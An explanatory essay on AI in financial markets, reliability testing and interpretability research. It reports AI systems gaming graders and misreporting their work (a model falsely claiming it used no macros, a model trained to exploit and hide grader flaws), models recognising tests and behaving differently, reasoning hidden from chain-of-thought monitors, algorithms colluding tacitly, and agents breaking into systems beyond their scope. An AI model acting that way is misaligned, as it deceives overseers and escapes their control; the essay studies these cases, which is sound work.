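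With a lot of random trading, the programs still earned more than competing traders would, but without any punishment. When a large order lost heavily through bad luck, the program gave it a low score and stopped trying it. When a large order did well by luck, the program kept using it until its score fell to a realistic level. This bias left both programs placing small orders, which were more profitable for both. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity" and the punishment pattern "artificial intelligence". In both cases, more collusion made prices less informative and trading harder.

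Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that "collusion" means a secret agreement, and the programs made none. This objection is mainly about the word, since the other investors lose money either way, but it has some force for the second pattern, where each program underrates large orders. The distinction also matters legally, because competition authorities usually look for communication or evidence of shared intent, and here they would find neither.

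The programs are very simple. They remember only one period, and their behavior took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to stabilize. At one trade a second, that would take about eight months to 1,600 years, although trading firms can train such programs in simulation. Dou and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. More advanced algorithms may learn much faster. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) simulated two firms setting product prices and found that a more advanced algorithm could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods. But learned punishments made a one-period price cut unprofitable in only 36% of runs, and the simulated market had none of the random trading that complicates finance.

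Trading agents built on frontier language models may not collude as the simple programs did. In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had Q-learning programs and language models decide whether to withdraw money from a simulated mutual fund. The Q-learning programs coordinated well but withdrew too much when there was a risk of default. The language models held differing beliefs, so they coordinated less and were harder to predict.

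Brunnermeier cites Dou, Goldstein and Ji when he warns of undetectable "pump-and-dump" schemes, in which traders push up a price and then sell to latecomers. Their experiment could not produce such a scheme, because the simulated asset expires at the end of each period, before anyone could resell it at a higher price. The programs do not understand people or even each other, since they track only situations, their own orders and their own profits. The researchers could also explain the punishment pattern by hiding one input.

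But even simple programs can be hard to predict. In the Atlanta Fed's panel discussion *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026), Thierry Foucault of the business school HEC Paris described a similar experiment in which algorithms set an asset's price and typically failed to reach the competitive level. He and his colleagues could easily describe the algorithms' behavior but found it very difficult to predict or explain. He warned that this makes policymaking harder because a regulator cannot tell how such algorithms would respond to a new rule.

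### Proposals for markets and central banks

Brunnermeier wants separate trading venues, one for slow, simple orders and another for fast trading dominated by AI. If AI trading failed, people could still trade on the slow venue, and using it daily would keep them in practice. But splitting a market makes trading harder in normal times. Firms would also have to be kept from trading freely on both venues, or a bad price on one would soon spread to the other.

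Brunnermeier suggests making collusion harder by batching orders, randomising when they trade and publishing less detailed data, so that traders cannot quickly spot and punish a cheat. The simulations support this for collusion sustained by punishment. But Dou and colleagues warn that limiting what algorithms can remember may strengthen the learning bias that produces the other kind, so regulators could encourage one kind of collusion while suppressing the other. Brunnermeier also suggests that the law could hold firms liable for outcomes and require them to prove they had not colluded. Brown's objection matters more here, because a firm could be penalised for conduct that nobody planned.

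He recommends strict, blunt rules for central banks, since every fine detail gives a cleverer opponent something to exploit. He admits that such rules are a retreat, because they penalise good and bad risks alike. He also says central banks should give up "constructive ambiguity", the habit of staying vague about whether they would rescue a bank so that nobody counts on it. AI could learn from past behaviour how central banks decide, so he would replace vagueness with random choice within announced limits. For instance, a central bank could announce that emergency loans will carry a penalty of one to two percentage points and draw the exact figure by lot.

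Central banks might also trade bonds of every maturity or steer credit themselves, instead of relying on markets to pass on their decisions, as they do now. They would depend less on markets they could not understand, but they would also learn less from them. The proposal is hard to reconcile with his own account, in which markets turn against a central bank precisely when it puts its balance sheet at stake. Ann Saphir of Reuters reported that bigger balance sheets and direct intervention in credit markets go against the preferences of the Federal Reserve's chairman, Kevin Warsh, and many of his counterparts.

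Supervisors could also try to influence how developers train the models that banks use. Brunnermeier suggests training a model to treat its stated goal as incomplete evidence of what people want, which would give it a reason to accept correction. But by his own reasoning, outsiders could not verify that the training had worked. He also wants supervisors to have a more capable model than any available to the public. That might help them predict how other models will behave, but they could not fully explain their own model either.

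His slides cite the withdrawal of Anthropic's Mythos in June 2026 as a sign of dependence. The stress tests he proposes for such events are the easiest of his ideas to defend, because it is useful for a bank to learn that it cannot work without a particular model, even if AI never comes to understand markets better than people do.

Like Danielsson, he doubts that authorities could just turn AI off, and he calls the "kill switch", a control that would stop all AI trading at once, partly an illusion. A fund that owns shares may rely on a program to keep adjusting the trades that protect it against a fall in prices. If a regulator switches the program off, the fund carries the whole risk. Lenders may then demand more security, forcing funds to sell just as the automated market makers that supply most of the market's buying and selling disappear. Human traders could not replace them. The switch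 would still work mechanically, but regulators would be afraid to use it. A working human venue would make the threat more believable, because essential trading could move there.

Brunnermeier presents all this as preparation for an unlikely, extreme scenario and gives no probability for it. He expects AI to make financial advice cheaper, catch more fraud and improve supervision, and writes that "on balance these advantages likely outweigh the downside risks."

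### The case that finance already has ways to cope

Raghuram Rajan, an economist at the University of Chicago, praised Brunnermeier's paper for raising concerns but doubted that AI changes the problem as much as the paper suggests. In his slides, *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*, he asks whether people are any less prone to misalignment and opacity than AI. Nobody can read a banker's mind, and bankers have often pursued bonuses at their employers' expense. Brunnermeier mentions Nick Leeson, whose hidden trades brought down Barings Bank in 1995. Rajan is right that hidden motives are not new to finance, but supervisors know what bankers generally want and fear, including money, dismissal and prison. Brunnermeier points out that an AI system does not respond to such incentives as a person does. A court can still punish the company that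 uses the system, but the company may not know how to correct its behavior.

Rajan also argues that lenders and regulators already have tools for dealing with parties they cannot understand, such as capital, collateral, supervision and limits on borrowing. A lender holding €110 of government bonds against a €100 loan does not need to know how the borrower makes decisions. His case is much stronger than Brunnermeier's when someone can put an upper limit on the loss in advance. These tools resemble the blunt rules that Brunnermeier recommends, so the two disagree less than they seem to. Collateral helps less when the market itself becomes erratic, because lenders use past price movements to judge how much they need. It also doesn't help a central bank that has misinterpreted a price.

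Rajan expects people with AI on both sides rather than people against AI. The paper's claim that traders would keep their advantage even if the central bank used AI is unsupported, which is a serious gap. A central bank could use AI to predict AI traders without being able to explain either. Brunnermeier's better point is about whether people could trust the prediction. If a bank checks one opaque model against others that are near-copies, they may all share the same mistake, so agreement among a hundred of them would be little more evidence than one model's prediction. The bank would also have to justify to the public a decision that its own staff could not explain.

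Rajan suggests that the greatest danger may be AI systems acting alike, as automated selling programs did in the 1987 crash. This danger seems easier to establish than the danger of AI understanding markets better than people understand AI, because even simple systems can all sell at once. He finds some reassurance in the differences between models, and shows three chatbots rewriting "Mary had a little lamb" in three different ways, though models that write differently may still trade alike. He also points out a tension between two of Brunnermeier's proposals. Brunnermeier wants regulators to discourage AI companies from making their products too different, so that customers can switch, but he also wants trading systems to be diverse. If the models became interchangeable, no single company would have so much power, but more of the models might fail in the same way.

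Rajan adds that AI might even steady a market by continuing to buy when people panic. The evidence so far is limited. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary of the mutual fund experiment, reports that language models were less prone to runs than Q-learning agents. At the Atlanta Fed panel, the investor and researcher Paul Kedrosky described testing models on thinly disguised versions of seven financial upheavals, including the Great Depression. The models tended to overreact to trivial problems and to assume that real crises would work out. That assumption would help in a needless panic but would be harmful if the banks really were insolvent.

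Rajan concludes that policy changes need more experience and debate. For central banks, the case for waiting is stronger than the case for acting now, because clear communication has benefits today and the opponent who would exploit it is still hypothetical. Waiting is riskier where a fallback depends on human traders, whose skills may be gone by the time a regulator decides markets need them.

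## The view that societies can rely safely on what they cannot explain

Rajan's point that lenders protect themselves with capital and collateral, without understanding the borrower, fits a broader view that people may rely on a system no one can explain once it has proved accurate enough at the job they give it. Defenders of this view value explanations but do not consider them necessary for safe use.

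### Why tested accuracy can matter more than an explanation

Medicine provides some of the best evidence, because doctors have often had convincing explanations for treatments that did not work. Surgeons long treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials eventually showed they were wrong. In the Carotene and Retinol Efficacy Trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because those who took the supplements had more cancer and a higher death rate. A trial can also show that a treatment works when nobody knows why, and doctors use many medicines on that basis.

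The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose a hospital can choose between two programs that read scans and raise equally few false alarms. One finds 95% of cancers, but nobody can explain its decisions. The other finds 90%, and its decisions are easy to follow. Among 1,000 patients with cancer, the second program will miss 50 more. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretable systems against the charge that preferring them is a "lethal prejudice". An accurate scan reading helps a patient only once a doctor acts on it, and an explanation may help the doctor notice when the program is wrong.

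A well-known case from pneumonia care gives some support to both sides. Researchers trained a neural network to predict which patients would die, and it was more accurate than the alternatives. But it predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma than for others. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which was keeping them alive. A hospital that used the score to decide who could safely go home would have put asthmatic patients in danger.

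Those who put accuracy first reply that the network's prediction was correct for patients who received the usual care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a different, untested decision. They would approve a program only for decisions on which it had proved accurate, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. That rule is sensible, but the researchers preferred a more transparent model because they could see and correct how it treated asthma. A trial might have revealed the danger only after some patients had gone without intensive care.

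### Whether people hold machines to a double standard

In 2018 a committee of Britain's House of Lords called it unacceptable to use an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, object that human decision-makers cannot meet this standard either. A loan officer can give a reason for refusing a loan, but she may not know that the applicant's scruffy clothes influenced her. People also invent reasons afterwards and sincerely believe them.

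Zerilli and colleagues draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explanations in terms of physics, of design, and of beliefs and desires. If Mary stays home on Saturday night because she is saving for a house, that reason is enough for her friends to understand her decision, and a full record of her brain activity would not help them. Zerilli and colleagues want AI systems to give this everyday kind of explanation, with the main reasons stated in terms the affected person can use. They support a legal right to an explanation and object only to rules that treat an account of the system's inner workings as the ideal.

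The psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues argue that people may ask for less explanation from one another than from AI systems because they overestimate how well they understand human decisions. Young (2022) summarised their paper for the British Psychological Society.

Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, reply that algorithms should meet a higher standard than people in two kinds of situation. Employers also have a practical reason to treat the two differently. They can rely on people they cannot explain partly because they know which human abilities tend to go together, and they know much less about this in a new kind of model. Someone who passes a law exam, for example, usually has many other abilities that the exam did not measure, such as remembering what a client said an hour ago. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight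 First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023 that reportedly scored among the top 10% on the bar exam. They say this reveals remarkably little about whether it could practise law.

The double-standard argument is therefore a good reason not to demand a full explanation of every decision, but it does not show that a model needs no more testing than a person.

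### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is the best-known case for managing AI with the tools societies already have. They call AI "normal" in the same sense as electricity and the internet. They argue that it may transform society, but over decades, and that people can stay in control of it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) stresses that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

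Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. When they reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict individuals' behaviour, such as crime or insurance risk, they found mostly simple statistical methods that were decades old. Developers find it harder to anticipate everything that could go wrong with a complex model. For instance, the software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors too many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, information that comes too late for a useful prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this failure as a reason for slow adoption. The failure also supports Amodei's case for interpretability, since someone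 who could see how much the model relied on antibiotic prescriptions might have caught the error before any hospital used it.

Institutions also learn from failures. After automated trading contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, regulators introduced new circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too fast. Among self-driving car companies, Cruise expanded aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind the more cautious Waymo. But Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that social media went differently, partly because researchers still disagree about which harms the recommendation algorithms caused. Crashes are easy to see and usually easy to trace to a company. Institutions may learn slowly or not at all from failures that are harder to trace, such as a loan that went bad after a model left a note out of a summary.

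In a mid-2025 interview with VentureBeat, Kapoor responded to Amodei's essay. He considers interpretability valuable but "not a silver bullet", and said it was "neither necessary nor sufficient" for safe behaviour. For example, companies can filter a model's answers without looking inside it. He also warned against the "fallacy of inscrutability", the belief that people cannot responsibly use or regulate a system unless they fully understand its internals. He thinks people should ask whether a system works reliably in real conditions.

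He is clearly right that interpretability is not sufficient, since people can misuse a model they understand perfectly or connect it to something it should not control. Whether it is necessary depends on how reliable the system has to be and whether tests can show that it is that reliable.

Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on resilience, a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they recall that teenagers could bring down major websites on the early internet. Defenders responded with better software, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws, rather than restricting access to computers. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that this transition was painful. They also concede that governments have invested too little in resilience, which requires many agencies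 to work together, whereas a government can restrict a few AI companies by executive order.

Their position has changed little since. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine-learning conference in July that the framework holds unless something breaks the trend, such as AI that repeatedly improves itself. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote in November that alignment is only one of many defences and that resilience is the most neglected of them. If they are right, societies could rely safely on AI they cannot explain, but they have not yet done much of the work this requires.

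The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the framework more fundamentally, rejecting both the forecast of slow adoption and the claim that people could control advanced AI without aligning it.

### How reliable AI agents are

An AI agent that gets 90% of tasks right on average may fail on the same 10% every time or on a different 10% each day, and a user can plan for the first pattern much more easily. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), by Stephan Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, borrows four criteria from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. A reliable system behaves consistently, copes with changed conditions, signals when it is likely to fail, and fails without doing severe damage.

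In *New Paper* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan tested agents built on 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The agents worked on two sets of tasks, one designed for general-purpose assistants and one that simulated customer service. Each agent tried every task five times, with reworded instructions, while the researchers introduced faults into its tools. They found that accuracy improved substantially over 18 months of model releases, but reliability improved only modestly. Consistency scores ranged from 30% to 75%. On one set of tasks, most models did no better than chance at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones.

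Rabanser and colleagues think autonomous work with high stakes requires between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy before unpredictable errors stop mattering. At 99.9%, an agent that handles 10,000 requests a day still gets ten wrong each day. They expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the one before, although a straight-line projection would take agents to perfect reliability in three years. Developers have since released stronger models, so the study's scores may be out of date, but it still shows why a buyer who looks only at average accuracy can overestimate how dependable an agent is.

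### How many trials it takes to show that failures are rare

*Keep The Future Human*, an essay that argues for strict human control of AI, asks developers of autonomous systems for a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Testing can provide both, but only to a limited extent.

Let p be the chance that a system fails in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance that it gets through n of them without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

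(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in n trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A developer with 10,000 tests and no failures therefore gets the earlier bound of 3 in 10,000. A bound of one in a million requires three million trials if none fail, or about 4.7 million if one does.

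A language model can write three million summaries quickly, but someone has to check them. If an expert needs 20 minutes for each, the checking takes a million hours, or a year's work for about 500 people. Testing takes far less work where a computer can check the answers, as with arithmetic and some programming.

For the most dangerous jobs, even easy checking is not enough. Aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, as Rabanser and colleagues note. By the rule of three, a test would need three billion hours without such an error, which is more than 340,000 years for one copy of the system, or 340 years for a thousand copies. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also considered combining several separately written programs,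 so that one could correct another. This would help greatly if the programs failed independently, but showing that they do at such low failure rates would also take an impossible amount of testing.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini approached the problem from the user's side in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose someone starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and watches it run for t hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is then

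t ÷ (t + s).

After one clean year, the chance of a second is therefore only 50%, and the chance of another clean year reaches 99% only after 99 clean years. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that other evidence, such as a good design process, could add some confidence, but not enough to replace that much testing.

Aircraft still fly with software because engineers don't rely on test results alone. They also review the software's design and trace its code back to written requirements, which is possible because the people who wrote the code can state their reasons for it. Nobody can review a large neural network's weights in this way. Kapoor's claim that interpretability is unnecessary is therefore convincing for work that can tolerate one error in every few thousand tasks, if tests show the model does at least that well. It is much less convincing for work that needs a failure rate too low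 for any test to establish.

### When tests stop resembling use

The rule of three applies only if the trials are a fair sample of real use and the system stays the same. Ten thousand tests without an error on the annual reports of large companies give little assurance that the system will be reliable for family businesses.

This assumption is weaker for AI, partly because developers update their models often. Wood and Rebera point out that people may not have time to review a system fully before a newly trained version replaces it. Strictly speaking, each new version starts with no trials. A bank that runs 10,000 tasks a day would need 300 days to collect three million clean results, and by then its supplier may have changed the model. Earlier results are still some evidence if the new version behaves much like the old one, but a bank that doesn't understand what the update changed has to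 run more tests to find out whether it does.

People also use general-purpose models in ways that nobody tested. When Microsoft released its Bing chatbot, its developers evidently did not expect conversations to last more than a few turns, and the chatbot behaved bizarrely in longer ones. Agents in the reliability study did substantially worse even when the researchers only reworded their instructions without changing the meaning.

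More testing can make up for some of this, but not if the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them. Three million trials without a failure would then show only how the model behaves when it detects a test. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem" and note that better AI also helps people detect it. They add that defenders can examine a system's internals, an advantage that depends partly on investment in interpretability. On this point they are closer to Amodei than Kapoor's interview suggests.

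### Limiting the damage when tests are wrong

Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect tests before release to catch everything. They say organisations will trust a system with consequential decisions only after it has worked reliably in less critical ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that companies should require a minimum level of reliability before an agent leaves its test environment, much as aircraft need certification before they enter service. Staged release is useful because it provides evidence from real work. But Danielsson and Uthemann's warning applies here, since success at easy tasks is weak evidence about hard ones. Staged release works best when each stage adds more of the same work. For example, an insurer could let a model settle 1% of its ordinary claims, then 10%, and learn a good deal from each step.

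Monitoring continues testing after a system is released. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a person should approve every decision, because people tend to start approving without checking. They prefer to have people step in when a system departs from its expected behaviour. A company can look for faults that raise no alarm by checking a random sample of the system's output. If a model omits an important note from one summary in 300, staff who reread 100 summaries a day will find an omission about every three days. If it does so once in a million summaries, they will take about 27 years on average to find one, so sampling, like testing, is poor at finding rare faults.

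Liability gives companies a reason to do this work, because they have to pay for the harm they cause. That reason is weaker when nobody can prove what caused a loss, which is a common difficulty with opaque systems. A company also cannot pay in full for damage that exceeds everything it owns.

The defenders' best reply is that engineers can limit what a system may do. Under the principle of "least privilege", they give a program access only to what its task requires. They can also make its actions reversible and design it to fall back on a safe default when something goes wrong. Suppose a shop's AI agent can issue refunds of up to €5,000 a day in total. As long as ordinary software outside the model enforces that limit, the shop cannot lose more than €5,000 a day through the agent's refunds, even if every test of the agent was misleading. The shop can rely on the limit without knowing how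 the agent works or how often it fails.

Such limits also make a system less useful, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to be constantly tempted to let AI complete larger tasks without human involvement. They hope the resulting errors will discourage this. Some jobs cannot have a low limit, because a single decision carries most of the risk. A hospital cannot cap the harm from a missed cancer the way a shop caps its refunds, so it still needs good evidence that the system will rarely miss one.

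## How well developers understand their models today

Tests cannot show that a system fails as rarely as the most dangerous jobs require. For those jobs, a developer would also have to explain how its model works, and at the end of 2026 no developer can do that for a frontier model. Researchers can explain many parts of these models with tools that did not exist two years ago, but they disagree about how much those partial explanations reveal about a model as a whole.

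### From neurons to features and circuits

For decades most people assumed that nobody could make sense of the inside of a neural network. Amodei recounts that Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, was one of the first to attempt it systematically. Researchers naturally started with single neurons, but this worked poorly for language models. In 2023 researchers at Anthropic graded the neurons of a very small model from 0 to 14 by how well a person could explain them, and the median neuron scored 0. In an OpenAI project that year, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure. Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, recalls both results in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) and argues that the field drew the wrong lesson from such evidence.

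Most researchers concluded that networks spread each concept over many neurons, so they began to look for features, patterns of activity that each stand for one concept, such as a bridge or a bug in computer code. To find them, they train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on a model's activations, the numbers its neurons produce as it reads a text. The autoencoder rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few patterns from a very large set, and researchers then check what each pattern responds to. In 2024 Anthropic found more than 30 million features this way in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. When the researchers strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge, so the feature evidently influenced its answers. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts, in which case 30 million would be about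 3% of them.

Knowing that a concept is present in a model does not explain how the model uses it. To study this, Anthropic's researchers in 2025 traced circuits, which are groups of features that affect one another, in a smaller commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model was writing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". It represented "rabbit" as a possible rhyme before it began the second line, although nobody had programmed it to plan ahead.

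The researchers said that circuit tracing gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases revealed only a small part of the mechanism. Most of the prompts were short, and the share would probably be lower for longer ones, such as a bank's request to summarise a 200-page annual report.

### Turning a model's numbers into sentences

Circuits are hard to read, even for specialists. In May 2026 Anthropic published a method that instead explains a model's activations in ordinary sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool, which is built from two copies of the model being studied.

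The first copy, the verbaliser, receives one activation, meaning a long list of numbers from a single layer at a single point in a text. It writes a description of what those numbers represent. The second copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to reproduce the original list. If h is the original and ĥ the reconstruction, the error is

‖h − ĥ‖²,

the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. A description that allows an accurate reconstruction must carry much of the information in the activation, just as a good description of a stranger lets a police artist draw a likeness.

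Training makes the error smaller. The reconstructor learns by the same kind of gradient step as any other network. The verbaliser's output is words, which cannot change by tiny amounts, so it learns by trial and error. It writes a description, the reconstructor turns the description back into numbers, and the training program makes descriptions with small errors more likely in future. The researchers then compare the result with a lazy reconstructor that always gives the average activation:

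score = 1 − (average error ÷ average error of the lazy guess)

A score of 0 is no better than the baseline guess, and 1 is perfect. The finished tools scored 0.6 to 0.8, so 20 to 40 percent of the variation was lost in the translation into words.

Anthropic used the method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. The verbaliser's descriptions suggested that the model persistently represented the user as a native Russian speaker, long before it wrote any Russian. The researchers suspected faulty training examples, searched for them, and found foreign-language questions that had been translated into English but paired with answers mistakenly left untranslated.

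In another case, the researchers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculating tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that, and circuit tracing supported this. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the point where the model gave its answer, so the researchers did not think it had planned to mislead anyone. Although the model was right in this case, a bank would still want to know if its model overrode its risk software without reporting it.

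Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried the method on a model with a planted flaw. Anthropic had trained this model to exploit the errors of the automated grader used in training, and to hide that it was doing so. AI agents given the verbaliser's descriptions could find the root cause without seeing the training data, which earlier tools had needed. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. But success depended on which layer of the model the descriptions came from. Those from just before the middle mentioned the grader's biases, while those from two thirds of the way through mentioned the model's individual habits but not the grader that linked them. An auditor who did not already know the flaw would have had no obvious reason to prefer one layer to the other.

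### Why a readable explanation can be wrong

Training rewards the verbaliser for text that the reconstructor can use, whether or not that text is true or readable to people. Plain copies of the model wrote nonsense, so the researchers first trained them on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of a passage. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. Some descriptions may sound plausible because one model has learned to imitate another's guesses.

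The verbaliser's explanations also include made-up details. Given a passage about Korean historical records, it named a source that the passage did not mention. Such false claims stayed about as common throughout training, although the reconstructions improved. Researchers can check claims about a passage by reading it, but they have no such check on claims about the model's reasoning, which is what they most want to understand. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, an essay, objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation produced an explanation, and that the verbaliser may make up the reasoning it is meant to reveal.

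Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede both points, but they have some evidence that the descriptions mean roughly what they appear to mean. If the two copies had developed a private code, rewording a description should have ruined the reconstruction, but paraphrasing it, shuffling its points or translating it into French did little damage. In another experiment, they changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description of the model's plan to rhyme with "rabbit". They then converted the original and edited descriptions back into numbers and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme as they intended.

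The researchers therefore read the descriptions for general themes, and they trust a claim more when it recurs at several points in a text. This is a sensible way to generate hypotheses that other methods can then confirm, as happened with the discovery of the faulty translations. It is a much weaker way to certify that a model is safe, because a fault missing from the descriptions gives researchers no hypothesis to test.

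The verbaliser also takes a lot of computation. It writes about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) for each activation, so reading every activation becomes impractical for texts of more than about 10,000 tokens. Many annual reports are far longer. Simpler tools need less computation and leave less room for fabrication. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents at each layer by multiplying its activations by a fixed table of numbers. The lens produces words for these concepts, but researchers still have to work out how the model uses the concepts.

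### When a model recognises a test

The best argument for looking inside models may be that tests have become less trustworthy. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action in order to pass. Neel Nanda and colleagues describe this in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025).

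Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on two contrasting prompts to find a direction that corresponded to recognising a test. They then repeated the tests while subtracting this direction from the activations, and the measured rate of misalignment rose to about 8%. The subtraction only partly suppressed the recognition, so the true rate may be different. Nanda and colleagues also warn that such interventions can have side effects, which make it hard to be sure that the results show what the model would otherwise have done. But a buyer who had seen only the result from before the subtraction would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

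A model may also recognise a test without writing anything about it. In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In one run, the model declined to blackmail the engineer, and its written reasoning didn't mention that the situation might be staged. But the verbaliser's description included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

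Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for similar signs in 16 sets of tests. In ten of them, descriptions from more than 5% of the runs showed signs that the model recognized it was being tested. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it might be in a test. Among 50 ordinary coding sessions, they found two apparent cases, both of them conversations about designing tests.

No one can directly observe whether a model has recognised a test, so the researchers checked whether their measure changed as expected. It rose when they pushed the activations towards test recognition and fell when they pushed them the other way. When they rewrote test questions to look like ordinary requests, it fell or stayed the same. The measure is useful for comparing tests, but it does not reliably show the share of runs in which the model recognised one. On the blackmail test, it missed cases in which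 the model had written down its suspicion, partly because the researchers sampled only 50 points in each long answer.

The method also gave evidence of a worse problem in the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, a later model. Anthropic told the model to complete a task without macros, which are small stored programs. The model used one anyway and added a line to its work saying it had used none. The descriptions suggested that the model was reasoning about a grader and treated the line as a way to mislead the grader, though none of this appeared in its written reasoning.

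### Two laboratories change course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team used to aim for complete reverse engineering, a full account of how a network computes its answers. In a December 2025 post, Nanda and colleagues announced that they had dropped this as their main goal. They now favour "pragmatic interpretability", in which they pick a problem that matters for safety, find a measurable version of it in today's models, and try the simplest method first.

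One reason was the team's disappointment with its earlier work. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging them largely by how accurately they reproduced a model's activations. The errors shrank without disappearing, and nobody knew how small they had to be. The tools often did poorly on practical tasks. For example, the researchers had expected classifiers built from the autoencoders' features to handle unfamiliar data better, but they mostly did not. Models also compensate when researchers disable one of their parts, which makes it hard to learn what that part did.

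Newer models also gave the team real examples of behaviour that researchers once had to imagine, such as deceiving people, recognising tests and exploiting flaws in how developers reward them. The Sonnet 4.5 episode persuaded Nanda and colleagues that partial understanding could be enough. The method that worked needed only one pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not beat it despite years of investment.

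Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, summarised him as believing that the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead. The DeepMind post is more cautious, calling full reverse engineering one bet among several without saying that everyone should stop pursuing it. An OpenAI researcher defends the approach in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, citing steady progress towards simpler and more faithful circuits, including OpenAI's work on models with most of their weights set to zero. So far that progress has come mainly from models much simpler than the ones people rely on.

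Anthropic made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (3 December 2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had historically focused on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but over the past year had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One of Lindsey's reasons is that models may be getting harder to monitor from the outside. Developers often check a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it answers. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its earlier models at solving problems without writing down the reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their reasoning only in their activations, a monitor that reads text will miss more of it.

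The other main reason is that developers increasingly need to investigate real misconduct. Lindsey mentions models that attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know why the model acted as it did, and its output alone may not show that.

These are good reasons, and the new priorities may help Anthropic meet its 2027 target of detecting most model problems, since detecting a problem does not require a complete explanation. But detecting most problems falls far short of showing that serious failures are as rare as aviation requires. Two of the field's leading teams no longer prioritize a full account of a network's mechanism, which was the closest thing interpretability might have offered to the design reviews that aircraft software goes through.

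### What an investigation can establish

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents in July 2026 illustrates the difficulty. Computer records can show which systems an agent reached and what it did there. One agent wrote that it was outside the intended scope, which is good evidence that it had registered the limit.

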